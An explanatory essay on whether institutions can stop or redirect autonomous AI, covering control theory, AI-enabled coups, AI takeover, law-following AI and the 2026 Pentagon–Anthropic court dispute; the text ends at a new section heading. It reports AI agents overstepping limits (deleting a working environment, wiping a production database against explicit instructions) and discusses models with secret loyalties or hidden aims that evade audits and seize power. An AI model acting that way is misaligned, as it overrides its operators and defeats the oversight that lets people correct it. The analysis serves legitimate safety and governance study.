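# When institutions cannot stop or redirect autonomous AI systems, and what this means for democratic control

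## What an institution needs in order to stop or redirect an AI system

Institutional control over an AI system is the ability of a government, court, regulator or company to stop or change what the system is doing. The fear that machines might escape such control is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The spread of AI agents has revived the fear. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment account, without a person approving each step. An autonomous system is one such agent or a group of them working together.

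METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what agents can do alone by their "time horizon". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best model's time horizon for software work was roughly five hours. By early March a newer model's was roughly twelve, though the test had so few long tasks that the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original series, which would turn twelve hours in March into twenty-four by July. It also reports that growth was still exponential in November, after METR had added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present this update in *AI R&D-relevant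 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Agents do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

An institution stops an autonomous system by ending its operation, everywhere or in one place, and redirects it by changing its goals, limits or methods while it keeps working. Redirecting requires far more of the institution. A clerk can cut the power without understanding what the system was doing. To redirect it, someone has to know what it does now, decide what it should do instead, find a way to make the change, and check over many cases that the behaviour has changed as intended and that nothing else has, all while the system continues to act. In an older, rule-based program, an official could at least find the offending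 rule and have a programmer rewrite it, but current systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data and contain no such rule to rewrite.

In one respect, stopping an AI system is harder than redirecting it, because stopping it leaves people without the service it provides. That loss can be very hard to accept even when the system is simple to switch off.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

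Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion". Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and buying a lottery ticket doesn't give anyone control over winning.

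The definition also separates whoever sets the goal, the "entity", from the means of reaching it, the "system". A ministry, for example, is an entity, and its staff, offices and software are its system. Chin and colleagues write the relation as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no. An entity is in control of goal g if some system s is available to it for which f(g, s) is yes. The notation is useful mainly for showing concisely that an entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even where one of them serves the other.

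Under this definition, control depends on what people can still get done, so an institution can lose control without any machine gaining it. This happens, for example, when a court is overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. An agency whose AI nobody can alter is also not in control, or not for long, even if the AI does exactly what the agency wants this year, because setting goals includes setting them again when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues describe an institution that buys an expensive AI system, finds that it works, and later wants something else from it. Replacing the system may be too expensive, or it may be practically impossible because the system runs by itself somewhere far away or on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can switch off. Researchers call a system's openness to correction "corrigibility".

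Control in this sense has four requirements, which the example of a public agency can illustrate. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefits applicants as high-risk, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. In a hypothetical later agency of the same kind, a group of AI agents handles the claims. The agents read applications, compare them with tax and bank records, suspend payments and write to claimants. No official looks at a case unless somebody appeals.

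The agency must first be able to set and change goals. Suppose parliament tells it to recover money lost to fraud, then, after a scandal, tells it to prioritize avoiding false accusations. Goals range from ideals such as fair treatment to operational settings such as the score at which an agent suspends a payment, and the new instruction has to be carried out at every level. This can fail at the top, if parliament is deadlocked, or at the bottom, if nobody can alter the setting. It can also fail more slowly, if officials come to treat the number of suspensions as the goal and forget what the suspensions were for.

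The institution also needs a working control loop, a term from cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things) for repeatedly noticing what a system does, deciding what to change, and making the change. The agency notices errors mainly through appeals, which arrive months late and come from people who know how to appeal. Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a bus company that plans its routes from app data and so never sees many of its elderly passengers. To decide well, officials also need a workable picture of how the agents behave. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby stated this requirement as a theorem in 1970, that a good regulator has to be a model of the thing it regulates. If nobody at the agency can explain why the agents pick the cases they pick, officials can only guess at how to correct them. Officials must also act on good information when they have it.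 Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had identified the danger of launching in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure launched anyway.

The agency also needs a wide enough range of responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a regulator can keep a system stable only if it has a suitable response to every kind of disturbance it will meet. If the agents can go wrong in ten ways that each need a different remedy, and officials have only four of those remedies, six kinds of error will go uncorrected. Responses must also be strong and fast enough. A heating system must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and its thermostat must read the temperature often enough; a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless with any heater. The agency must also be able to handle the number of errors, because officials who can reopen one suspended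 claim in an afternoon cannot reopen ten thousand in that time.

A response is useless if nobody will use it, so Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force had planes but operated only during office hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. Elections also count as variety. A society loses some of its capacity to correct its mistakes if it holds elections too far apart and cannot remove dangerous leaders between them.

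The remaining requirement is that the goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. If the agency scores its agents on money recovered, they may get good scores most quickly by suspending the people least able to object. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want, and it can arise without ill will. Chin and colleagues presume that the software in the Dutch case had been optimising for features related to nationality and income. An agency can use rules to bring its agents' behaviour into line with its goals, but rules reduce variety. Requiring an official's signature on every suspension would probably reduce both the false accusations and the number of claims that the agency can handle.

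### Five links

Those requirements describe control in general. For the narrower business of stopping or redirecting one AI system, they come down to five links:

1. The institution must notice that something is wrong while there is still time to act.
2. It must decide what to do, whether that is to stop the system or to change it in some particular way.
3. It must have the authority to give that order to whoever runs the system.
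4. The order must take effect in the machines themselves.
5. The institution, and the people who rely on it, must survive without the system, or without whatever part of it the order removes.

Noticing and deciding come from the control loop. Whether an order takes effect depends on intervention and variety, and also on alignment, since a misaligned system might conceal what it does or resist the change. Survival also depends on variety, in the form of fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and other systems that could take over the work. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. Service got much worse in unusual cases, and the company started hiring again. It could do that because plenty of people can learn to answer customer complaints. A benefits agency whose last experienced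 caseworker retired five years ago would take longer to replace the lost expertise.

The four requirements do not include authority. Chin and colleagues consider anything that can set goals, from a truck driver to a state, and do not require it to be entitled to pursue those goals in order to have control. But a public body's instruction counts as an order only if the body has that entitlement.

The five links work in series, so the whole chain fails if any one of them breaks. A regulator without jurisdiction cannot act even if it knows exactly what the agents are doing. A last-resort power, meaning a legal power to order a shutdown in an emergency, is no help if the hospitals fail an hour later. Small weaknesses also multiply. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This figure is only an illustration,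 because real links are not independent. For example, an agency short of skilled staff will be both slow to notice a problem and badly placed to decide what to do. Delays at each link also add up. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a working environment at Amazon's cloud service, and the outage lasted more than 13 hours. A committee that meets once a week would have been too slow to help end it.

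### Cannot, will not, has not noticed

An institution may leave a harmful system running because it cannot stop it, because it is unwilling to, or because it does not know there is anything to stop. It may be unwilling because the system is popular or profitable, or because a rival has one. The people harmed will find it hard to tell these cases apart, but the remedies have little in common. Unwillingness is a political fault that voters or shareholders can in principle punish, while ignorance calls for better information. Only inability is loss of institutional control in the strict sense, meaning that no institution entitled to stop or redirect a system can do so in time and without unacceptable losses. The Dutch affair looks like unwillingness or ignorance, since a scoring program cannot resist an official who switches it off.

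Writers on AI safety make a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes active loss as an AI system behaving in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in the system's decisions as reasons for passive loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control.

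Passive loss looks at first like mere unwillingness, and it may not stay that way. An agency that decides every year against keeping its caseworkers in practice is free, in each of those years, to decide otherwise. Then comes a year when there are none left. Its unwillingness has turned into inability, and nobody ever took a decision to that effect. (Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, is the same worry on the scale of a whole society.)

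### Degrees of loss

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that older writing treated loss of control as a threshold, with humans either in control of the machine or not. The phrase now covers everything from a chatbot slipping past a guardrail to human extinction. A threshold does not suit institutions well, because they can lose control of a part and keep control of the whole. The Titanic would have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five.

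*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies cases by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI system from doing more and stopping what it has already set off. The paper uses these two measures to define three categories. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

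The bands come from a review of 130 works, which contained 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Their estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four end in human extinction. The border between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for events of national importance, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios exceed it, so they leave out the smaller failures that an agency or regulator would probably meet first.

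The method has another weakness. The scenarios contain little detail on how hard the harm would be to interrupt, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure to measure both severity and persistence. This matters for institutions because the five links are about persistence, which still has no measure of its own. The concept is nevertheless useful because it separates how long a harm lasts from how hard it is to end. The Dutch accusations went on for years, even though stopping the software required a decision and was not technically difficult.

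What counts as loss of control depends heavily on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it narrowly, as general-purpose AI running "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control would be enormously expensive or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between enormously expensive and impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that, under this definition, loss of control arguably happens already. For example, a coding system wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Nobody had reliably directed the system, but regaining control was simple, so the incident fits the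 Code's definition but not the report's.

Loss of institutional control falls between the two. It excludes an episode that somebody easily ends within hours, but it does not require a system to be beyond everyone's control. For example, the institutions entitled to stop an AI system may have lost control of it even though it still obeys the plotters using it in a coup.

Experts differ widely on how likely the severe cases are. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think such outcomes are implausible because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to be met: abilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. The report, published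 in February, judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to undermine control, but METR's later figures have superseded that judgement, at least for software. Propensity is much less settled. Institutions largely control deployment, since they choose how critical the setting is, what an AI system can access and what it may do without asking.

The sceptics' argument from monitoring assumes that somebody in an institution will notice the problem, decide to act, have the authority to do so and give an order that works. That may happen, but it is the point in dispute. The argument from missing abilities, even if it is sound, applies only to active loss of control, the only kind the report's chapter covers. People can neglect the oversight of an ordinary machine, which is why Chin and colleagues hold that loss of control is possible with AI far below superintelligence, and has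 been for a long time.

### Whether anyone ever had control

Some critics object to describing the problem as one of control. Lee (2021) argued that humans never had control and so cannot lose it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) draw on social theory to argue that political and similar systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, and that outsiders can disturb them but never command them. They regard control as a fantasy and propose "attunement" instead, which means intervening in ways that the system's own logic can absorb. This view is clearly right in part, since a minister's order does not make a whole ministry act in unison.

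Chin and colleagues answer that control was never absolute and does not need to be. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep. They also note that the techniques of attunement, such as observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions, are very close to what they mean by control. Without the concept of control, people cannot tell which situations they can steer.

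The reply seems right, so the fair comparison for a benefits agency run by AI agents is the same agency run by human caseworkers, who were slow, made mistakes and sometimes ignored their instructions. But different caseworkers made different mistakes, and a manager could question them or replace them a few at a time. Agents from a single supplier may all fail in the same way at the same time. In 2025, according to figures that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces, so one such failure could affect many institutions at once.

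## AI that nobody commands compared with AI that obeys one government

An AI system that stops and changes course on command can still endanger a democracy, if all the commands come from one person who will not leave office. This is a different danger from a system that nobody commands. The two are easy to confuse, because either way citizens, parliaments and courts cannot affect what the system does. Two tests tell them apart:

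1. If the head of government ordered the system to stop, would it stop?
2. If voters replaced that head of government, would the system serve the successor?

A system that has escaped institutional control fails the first test, while one that a ruler has captured passes the first but fails the second. The Dutch fraud-scoring program would have passed both, so a system can pass both tests and still cause harm.

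| Case | Does it stop when the head of government orders it to? | Does it serve an elected successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government software | Yes | Yes |
| AI that nobody commands | No | No |
| AI loyal to the ruler in person | Yes | No |
| AI secretly loyal to someone outside government | Only if that person agrees | Only if that person agrees |
| Misaligned AI that a ruler wrongly trusts | At first | No |
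| AI that follows the law | Yes, if the order is lawful | Yes |

"Head of government" is shorthand here for whoever has the lawful authority to stop the system, because some systems should ignore the actual head of government. If a prime minister orders the shutdown of software that an independent commission uses to count votes, and the software keeps counting, the system is still under control, because the commission has the authority to stop it. The second test has a bigger gap because it assumes that voters can still replace their rulers. A ruler might use AI built to serve any successor to spy on opponents, prosecute them selectively, fill the country with propaganda and win every later election, so that no successor ever took office.

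To a government, an AI system that someone else secretly controls looks the same as one that nobody controls, because in both cases the government's orders have no effect.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of AI that serves one ruler. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group using AI systems that obey them. The paper's argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to take part in a coup or stand aside, officials have to carry out the new ruler's orders, and workers have to keep the economy going. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect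 other soldiers to be too. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025 they judged such AI far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They identify three risk factors.

The simplest case is AI that is loyal to one leader. Leaders have always had to reckon with the chance that a soldier or official will refuse an illegal order, leak it, or carry it out slowly. An AI replacement may have no such scruples. According to the paper, AI probably won't be slavishly loyal by default, since there will be pressure for any system an army uses to obey the law. Its scenarios depend more on ambiguity and haste. In one, an army that feels threatened by a rival buys robots trained to follow both the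 law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president insists that AI systems across the executive branch put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

Secret loyalty is harder to guard against. A secretly loyal system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. According to the paper, the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow instructions could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass it on until the armed forces bought one of these models, and no other human would need to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide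 their real aims until they can act on them. In 2025 this kind of deception was crude and easy to discover, and putting it into a major model would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. As AI takes over AI research, there are fewer colleagues to do that work or notice it.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would be dangerous even if the army used no AI. Rising costs may leave only a few developers. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. A chief executive or head of state could demand access that nobody else has, citing productivity or national security. They could then use the systems to design weapons and build them in automated factories, or to get better political advice than any of their opponents. They could also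 hack into any autonomous weapons the army used.

These factors make each other worse. The report illustrates this with a fictional Dr Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it build a secret loyalty to him into all later systems. The military deploys these systems after its tests fail to detect the loyalty. When the president moves towards a war that Reeves opposes, Reeves has robots surround the White House. The robots are out of control by the two tests because the president cannot stop them, even though Reeves commands them all.

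The report explains how the risk could arise much better than it shows how likely it is. It calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no numerical estimate, and its evidence for the later steps consists of scenarios. But its observation about soldiers and officials is hard to dismiss, because constitutions rely heavily on people who can refuse orders, though this is usually unwritten.

### The steps of an AI takeover

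In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, summarises the usual argument for taking this seriously. AI keeps improving, perhaps faster and faster, because AI tools help to build better AI and profits pay for more research. AI systems come to outperform people in many fields, perhaps to outnumber them, and to run important parts of armies and economies. Some of these systems pursue goals, and they will tend to seek money, technology and influence because these are useful for nearly any goal. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that these systems' goals include any concern for people. If the systems can coordinate, they might then be able to take control.

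Bales says the argument is far from decisive. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the danger.

An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover both begin with large numbers of very capable AI systems inside important institutions. A coup also needs a person who wants power and is willing to break the law to get it, while a takeover needs an AI whose goals are wrong in a way that leads it to seek power. The plotter's orders coordinate the systems in a coup, but in a takeover the systems would have to coordinate among themselves, and Bales treats their ability to do so as an open question.

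The most important difference is that an AI takeover happens only if alignment fails, while a coup using AI can happen either way, because a developer who can align AI with the good of society can also align it with one person. Solving alignment would therefore remove much of the risk of a takeover but leave most of the risk of a coup.

### Who gains, and whether anyone can reverse it

A coup benefits at least one person, while an AI takeover may benefit no one. For everyone else the two outcomes are closer, and Bales's three forms of disempowerment can be used to compare them. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines all three for AI takeover,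 but they can also apply to coups.

Domination occurs in both the coup and the takeover. Incapacitation could occur in either, since a dictator or a machine might wreck daily life or leave it alone. It can also occur on a much smaller scale. If a benefits agency's AI agents wrongly suspended payments and nobody could restart them, claimants would go hungry while elections carried on as usual. Only disenfranchisement clearly separates the coup from the takeover. Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence, so humanity still has a say under a dictator, but almost no individual does, and the distinction will be little comfort to citizens who have lost the vote.

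Bales also remarks in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a democracy losing it. He doesn't develop the point, but it bears on the first test, because an institution's loss of control is a loss to citizens only so far as the institution answered to them. If an autocrat's surveillance system stopped obeying the autocrat, that would count as a failure under the test, but the autocrat's subjects might well be better off. They might also not be, because the system's disobedience would not give them control of it.

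People can at least bargain with a human ruler, who wants things, fears things and eventually dies. Until now, rulers have also needed generals, officials and taxpayers, who could withdraw their support. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) describes how AI might weaken each of these limits. Loyal AI could replace the ruling coalition, and automation could make strikes and mutinies pointless. A lasting lead in AI could protect the regime from foreign rivals, and values built into AI systems could outlive the ruler who chose them. Forethought's coup report notes that the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI, which gives anyone invited to join such a plot a good reason to refuse.

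People could bargain with AI that nobody commands only if they had something it needed. They might early on, since they would still be running the power stations and chip factories, but later they might not.

The extreme versions of both dangers could last indefinitely. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, and Stix and colleagues define strict loss of control as permanent. In less extreme cases, a ruler is probably easier to outlast than an AI that nobody commands. A ruler can change their mind, and their death or a quarrel over the succession gives opponents an opening, unless the AI goes on pursuing the dead ruler's aims.

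### Which danger is worse, and which is likelier

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson argues that a human takeover would probably be worse. He writes that today's models are kinder and more honest than most people because developers reward them for being helpful and decent, whereas evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it.

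As Davidson says, though, we should compare the kind of AI that would seize power with the kind of person who would, rather than the average AI with the average person. If an AI seized power, its training would have gone badly wrong, and its values might be very bad, since people know much less about the possible values of machines than about those of humans. A person who seizes a country is likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless. Such a person may also be vengeful or sadistic, which there is no reason to expect of a machine whose values are merely strange.

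To decide between the two cases, Davidson distinguishes good values from a willingness to accept correction, both of which training is meant to instil. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on its willingness to accept correction. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI had not learned to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad. He adds that an AI able to take over would be clever enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes, though he grants that a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

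He also gives good reasons to doubt his conclusion. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting work done, with only a little training in decency at the end. They might then use the future for something of no value to anyone. A ruler whose position was secure might have less reason to mistreat people. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalled that several people there had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

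Davidson's case relies on how polite chatbots are now, which is weak evidence of how a system would behave after overthrowing its makers. Machine values are so uncertain that neither ranking deserves much confidence. The comparison also concerns the value of the long-term future. It is of little use to a parliament deciding what to prevent, because either outcome would abolish the parliament.

It is just as unsettled which of the two is more likely. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks power-seeking AI takeover as the world's most pressing problem and puts power concentration close behind, partly because some of the same dynamics drive both. A coup seems more likely in that it requires no technical failure and has a familiar motive, but less likely in that nearly everyone who now has power would lose by it and has reason to prevent it. An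 AI takeover requires no human plotter, but it would happen only if every step of a speculative argument held. Bales notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while the other two winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously.

The two dangers are also connected. If developers unknowingly produce AI that only pretends to share their aims, a plotter may use it to stage a coup. Forethought's coup report says that such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the AI removes the plotter. The coup would make an AI takeover considerably easier, because the plotter would already have put AI in command of weapons, dismissed the officials who might have objected, and disabled the courts. A plotter is also badly placed to notice the problem, because the plot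 must be kept secret from the outside experts who could examine the AI for hidden aims. People who worry only about AI takeover therefore still have a reason to care about coups, and would-be dictators have a reason to care about AI takeover, since they especially need well-aligned AI.

### Where the remedies conflict and where they coincide

People who want to keep AI under control want it to obey its operators, while people who want to prevent coups want it to refuse some orders. The coup report argues that autonomous military systems should make their own judgements and sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is legal. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to its human operators. A robot army that decides for itself which orders to obey is close to what people who fear an AI takeover most want to avoid.

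Distinguishing refusal to act from refusal to stop removes much of this conflict. A system could decline to fire on a parliament and still shut down whenever it is told to. The report recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it works even if the AI behaves unexpectedly. But somebody has to control the switch, and a president who cannot make the robots attack parliament may still be able to switch off the ones guarding it. The report also recommends that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This goes well beyond refusal, since the system would be acting against its own user without instructions.

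The number of developers raises a similar conflict. Putting all advanced AI work into one government project could reduce the pressure to race and make it harder for spies, or the AI itself, to smuggle a model out. But nobody outside the project would be able to check its work. The report advises against centralising unless other risks make it necessary, and says any such project would need oversight by courts and legislative committees as well as the executive.

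The remedies coincide most clearly in audits for hidden loyalties. In an alignment audit, investigators look for objectives that a model does not reveal. For the most part it makes no difference to them whether an executive planted the objective or it arose by accident in training. Other safeguards also serve both purposes:

- Different teams control different stages of a model's development, and several people review all the code.
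- The developer takes a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters, and stores copies in several safe places.
- Armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that a flaw or a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems does not affect all of them.

An audit for hidden loyalties is limited by the auditors' access and tools. Auditors need the model's internals and training data, and ideally the code with its full history. If the company's AI is much more advanced than theirs, it may hide things they cannot find. An AI that the company uses to conduct the audit may have the same hidden loyalty as the model being audited.

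### AI that follows the law

AI systems that obey the law rather than whoever is in charge might avoid both dangers. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argued for this in 2025, calling it law-following AI. In the coup report, the rule that AI should follow the law and not help anyone break it is one of only two that help prevent every route to a coup; the other is to share general-purpose abilities widely. A law-following system does what its operators ask within legal limits, so it remains useful and controllable. It passes the second test almost by definition, because the law determines who holds office after an election.

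The difficulty with making AI obey the law is deciding what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, so the system has to side with one of them, and it may know too little about the situation to judge. Human officials face this difficulty too, but copies of one model will all reach the same conclusion. Someone planning a coup could also use AI to prepare a legal justification good enough to persuade the AI that guards against coups.

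Davidson and his co-authors consider three ways an AI could settle cases where its rules are ambiguous, and find a serious problem with each. It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but those people would hold enormous power if they had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. It could predict what a committee or court would decide, but a court that every AI obeyed without question could itself seize power. Real courts can't do that, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that announced it was taking over the government. Or the AI could rely on its own reading of the text, but then an unforeseen loophole might be enough to allow a seizure of power. Asking the AI to predict what a committee would decide in good faith is more promising but harder to define. Their firmest advice is to test models on a very large number of strange and controversial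 cases before relying on them.

The law also has gaps. Building a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so it would need its own prohibition. And a leader who dismantles democracy step by step often does it through legislation. An AI that follows the law will follow the new law as well. Law-following AI therefore protects a constitution best against sudden, plainly illegal attacks on it, and offers much less against slow and lawful ones. (The same is true of gradual disempowerment, which breaks no law at all.)

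### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, some of these questions reached court in a dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

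In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

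On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

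A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no basis under the relevant law for calling it a risk. The government had at first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but by then both sides accepted that it could not. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

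On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the act as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, and wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority answered the point that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the act was about sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic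 would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply-chain risk, because the laws define the term differently and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because one court found that the government had punished a critic, while the other found that it had dropped a supplier for refusing a contract term.

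Replacing Claude took longer than planned. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still unfinished. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October and that the delay occurred because so many systems contained it. One of them was Maven, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. The Pentagon had also expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights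 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing on 16 November.

By the two tests, the Pentagon's Claude was under control. The department could stop using it and did, though this took more than seven months, and its agreement was with the government, not with one president. The Pentagon feared that somebody else could stop it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and a senior official wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The fear was weak for the version already installed, which Anthropic could not reach. It was more reasonable for later versions, since any army that needs a supplier's next model depends on what the supplier intends to do.

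Anthropic's limit on weapons addressed the fear that a machine might make lethal mistakes, which is closer to the danger of AI that nobody commands. Its limit on surveillance addressed the fear that a machine would do exactly what the government told it, and Amodei had written publicly about the risk of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted was illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

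Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the concentration of power through AI. It also raises problems for two of the remedies in the coup report. The report recommends limits in government contracts, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. That proved true, but the government could punish the supplier and buy elsewhere. The report also recommends that armed forces use several suppliers, but having several allowed the Pentagon to drop the one that insisted on limits. Contract terms will restrain a government only if most suppliers insist on the same ones.

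Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the military fights. Amodei publicly agreed that military decisions belong to the department, but objected that the law had not caught up with what AI could do. Congress could meet both concerns by writing the two limits into law, so that "all lawful uses" would exclude the uses they prohibit.

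## Who may legally order an AI system to stop

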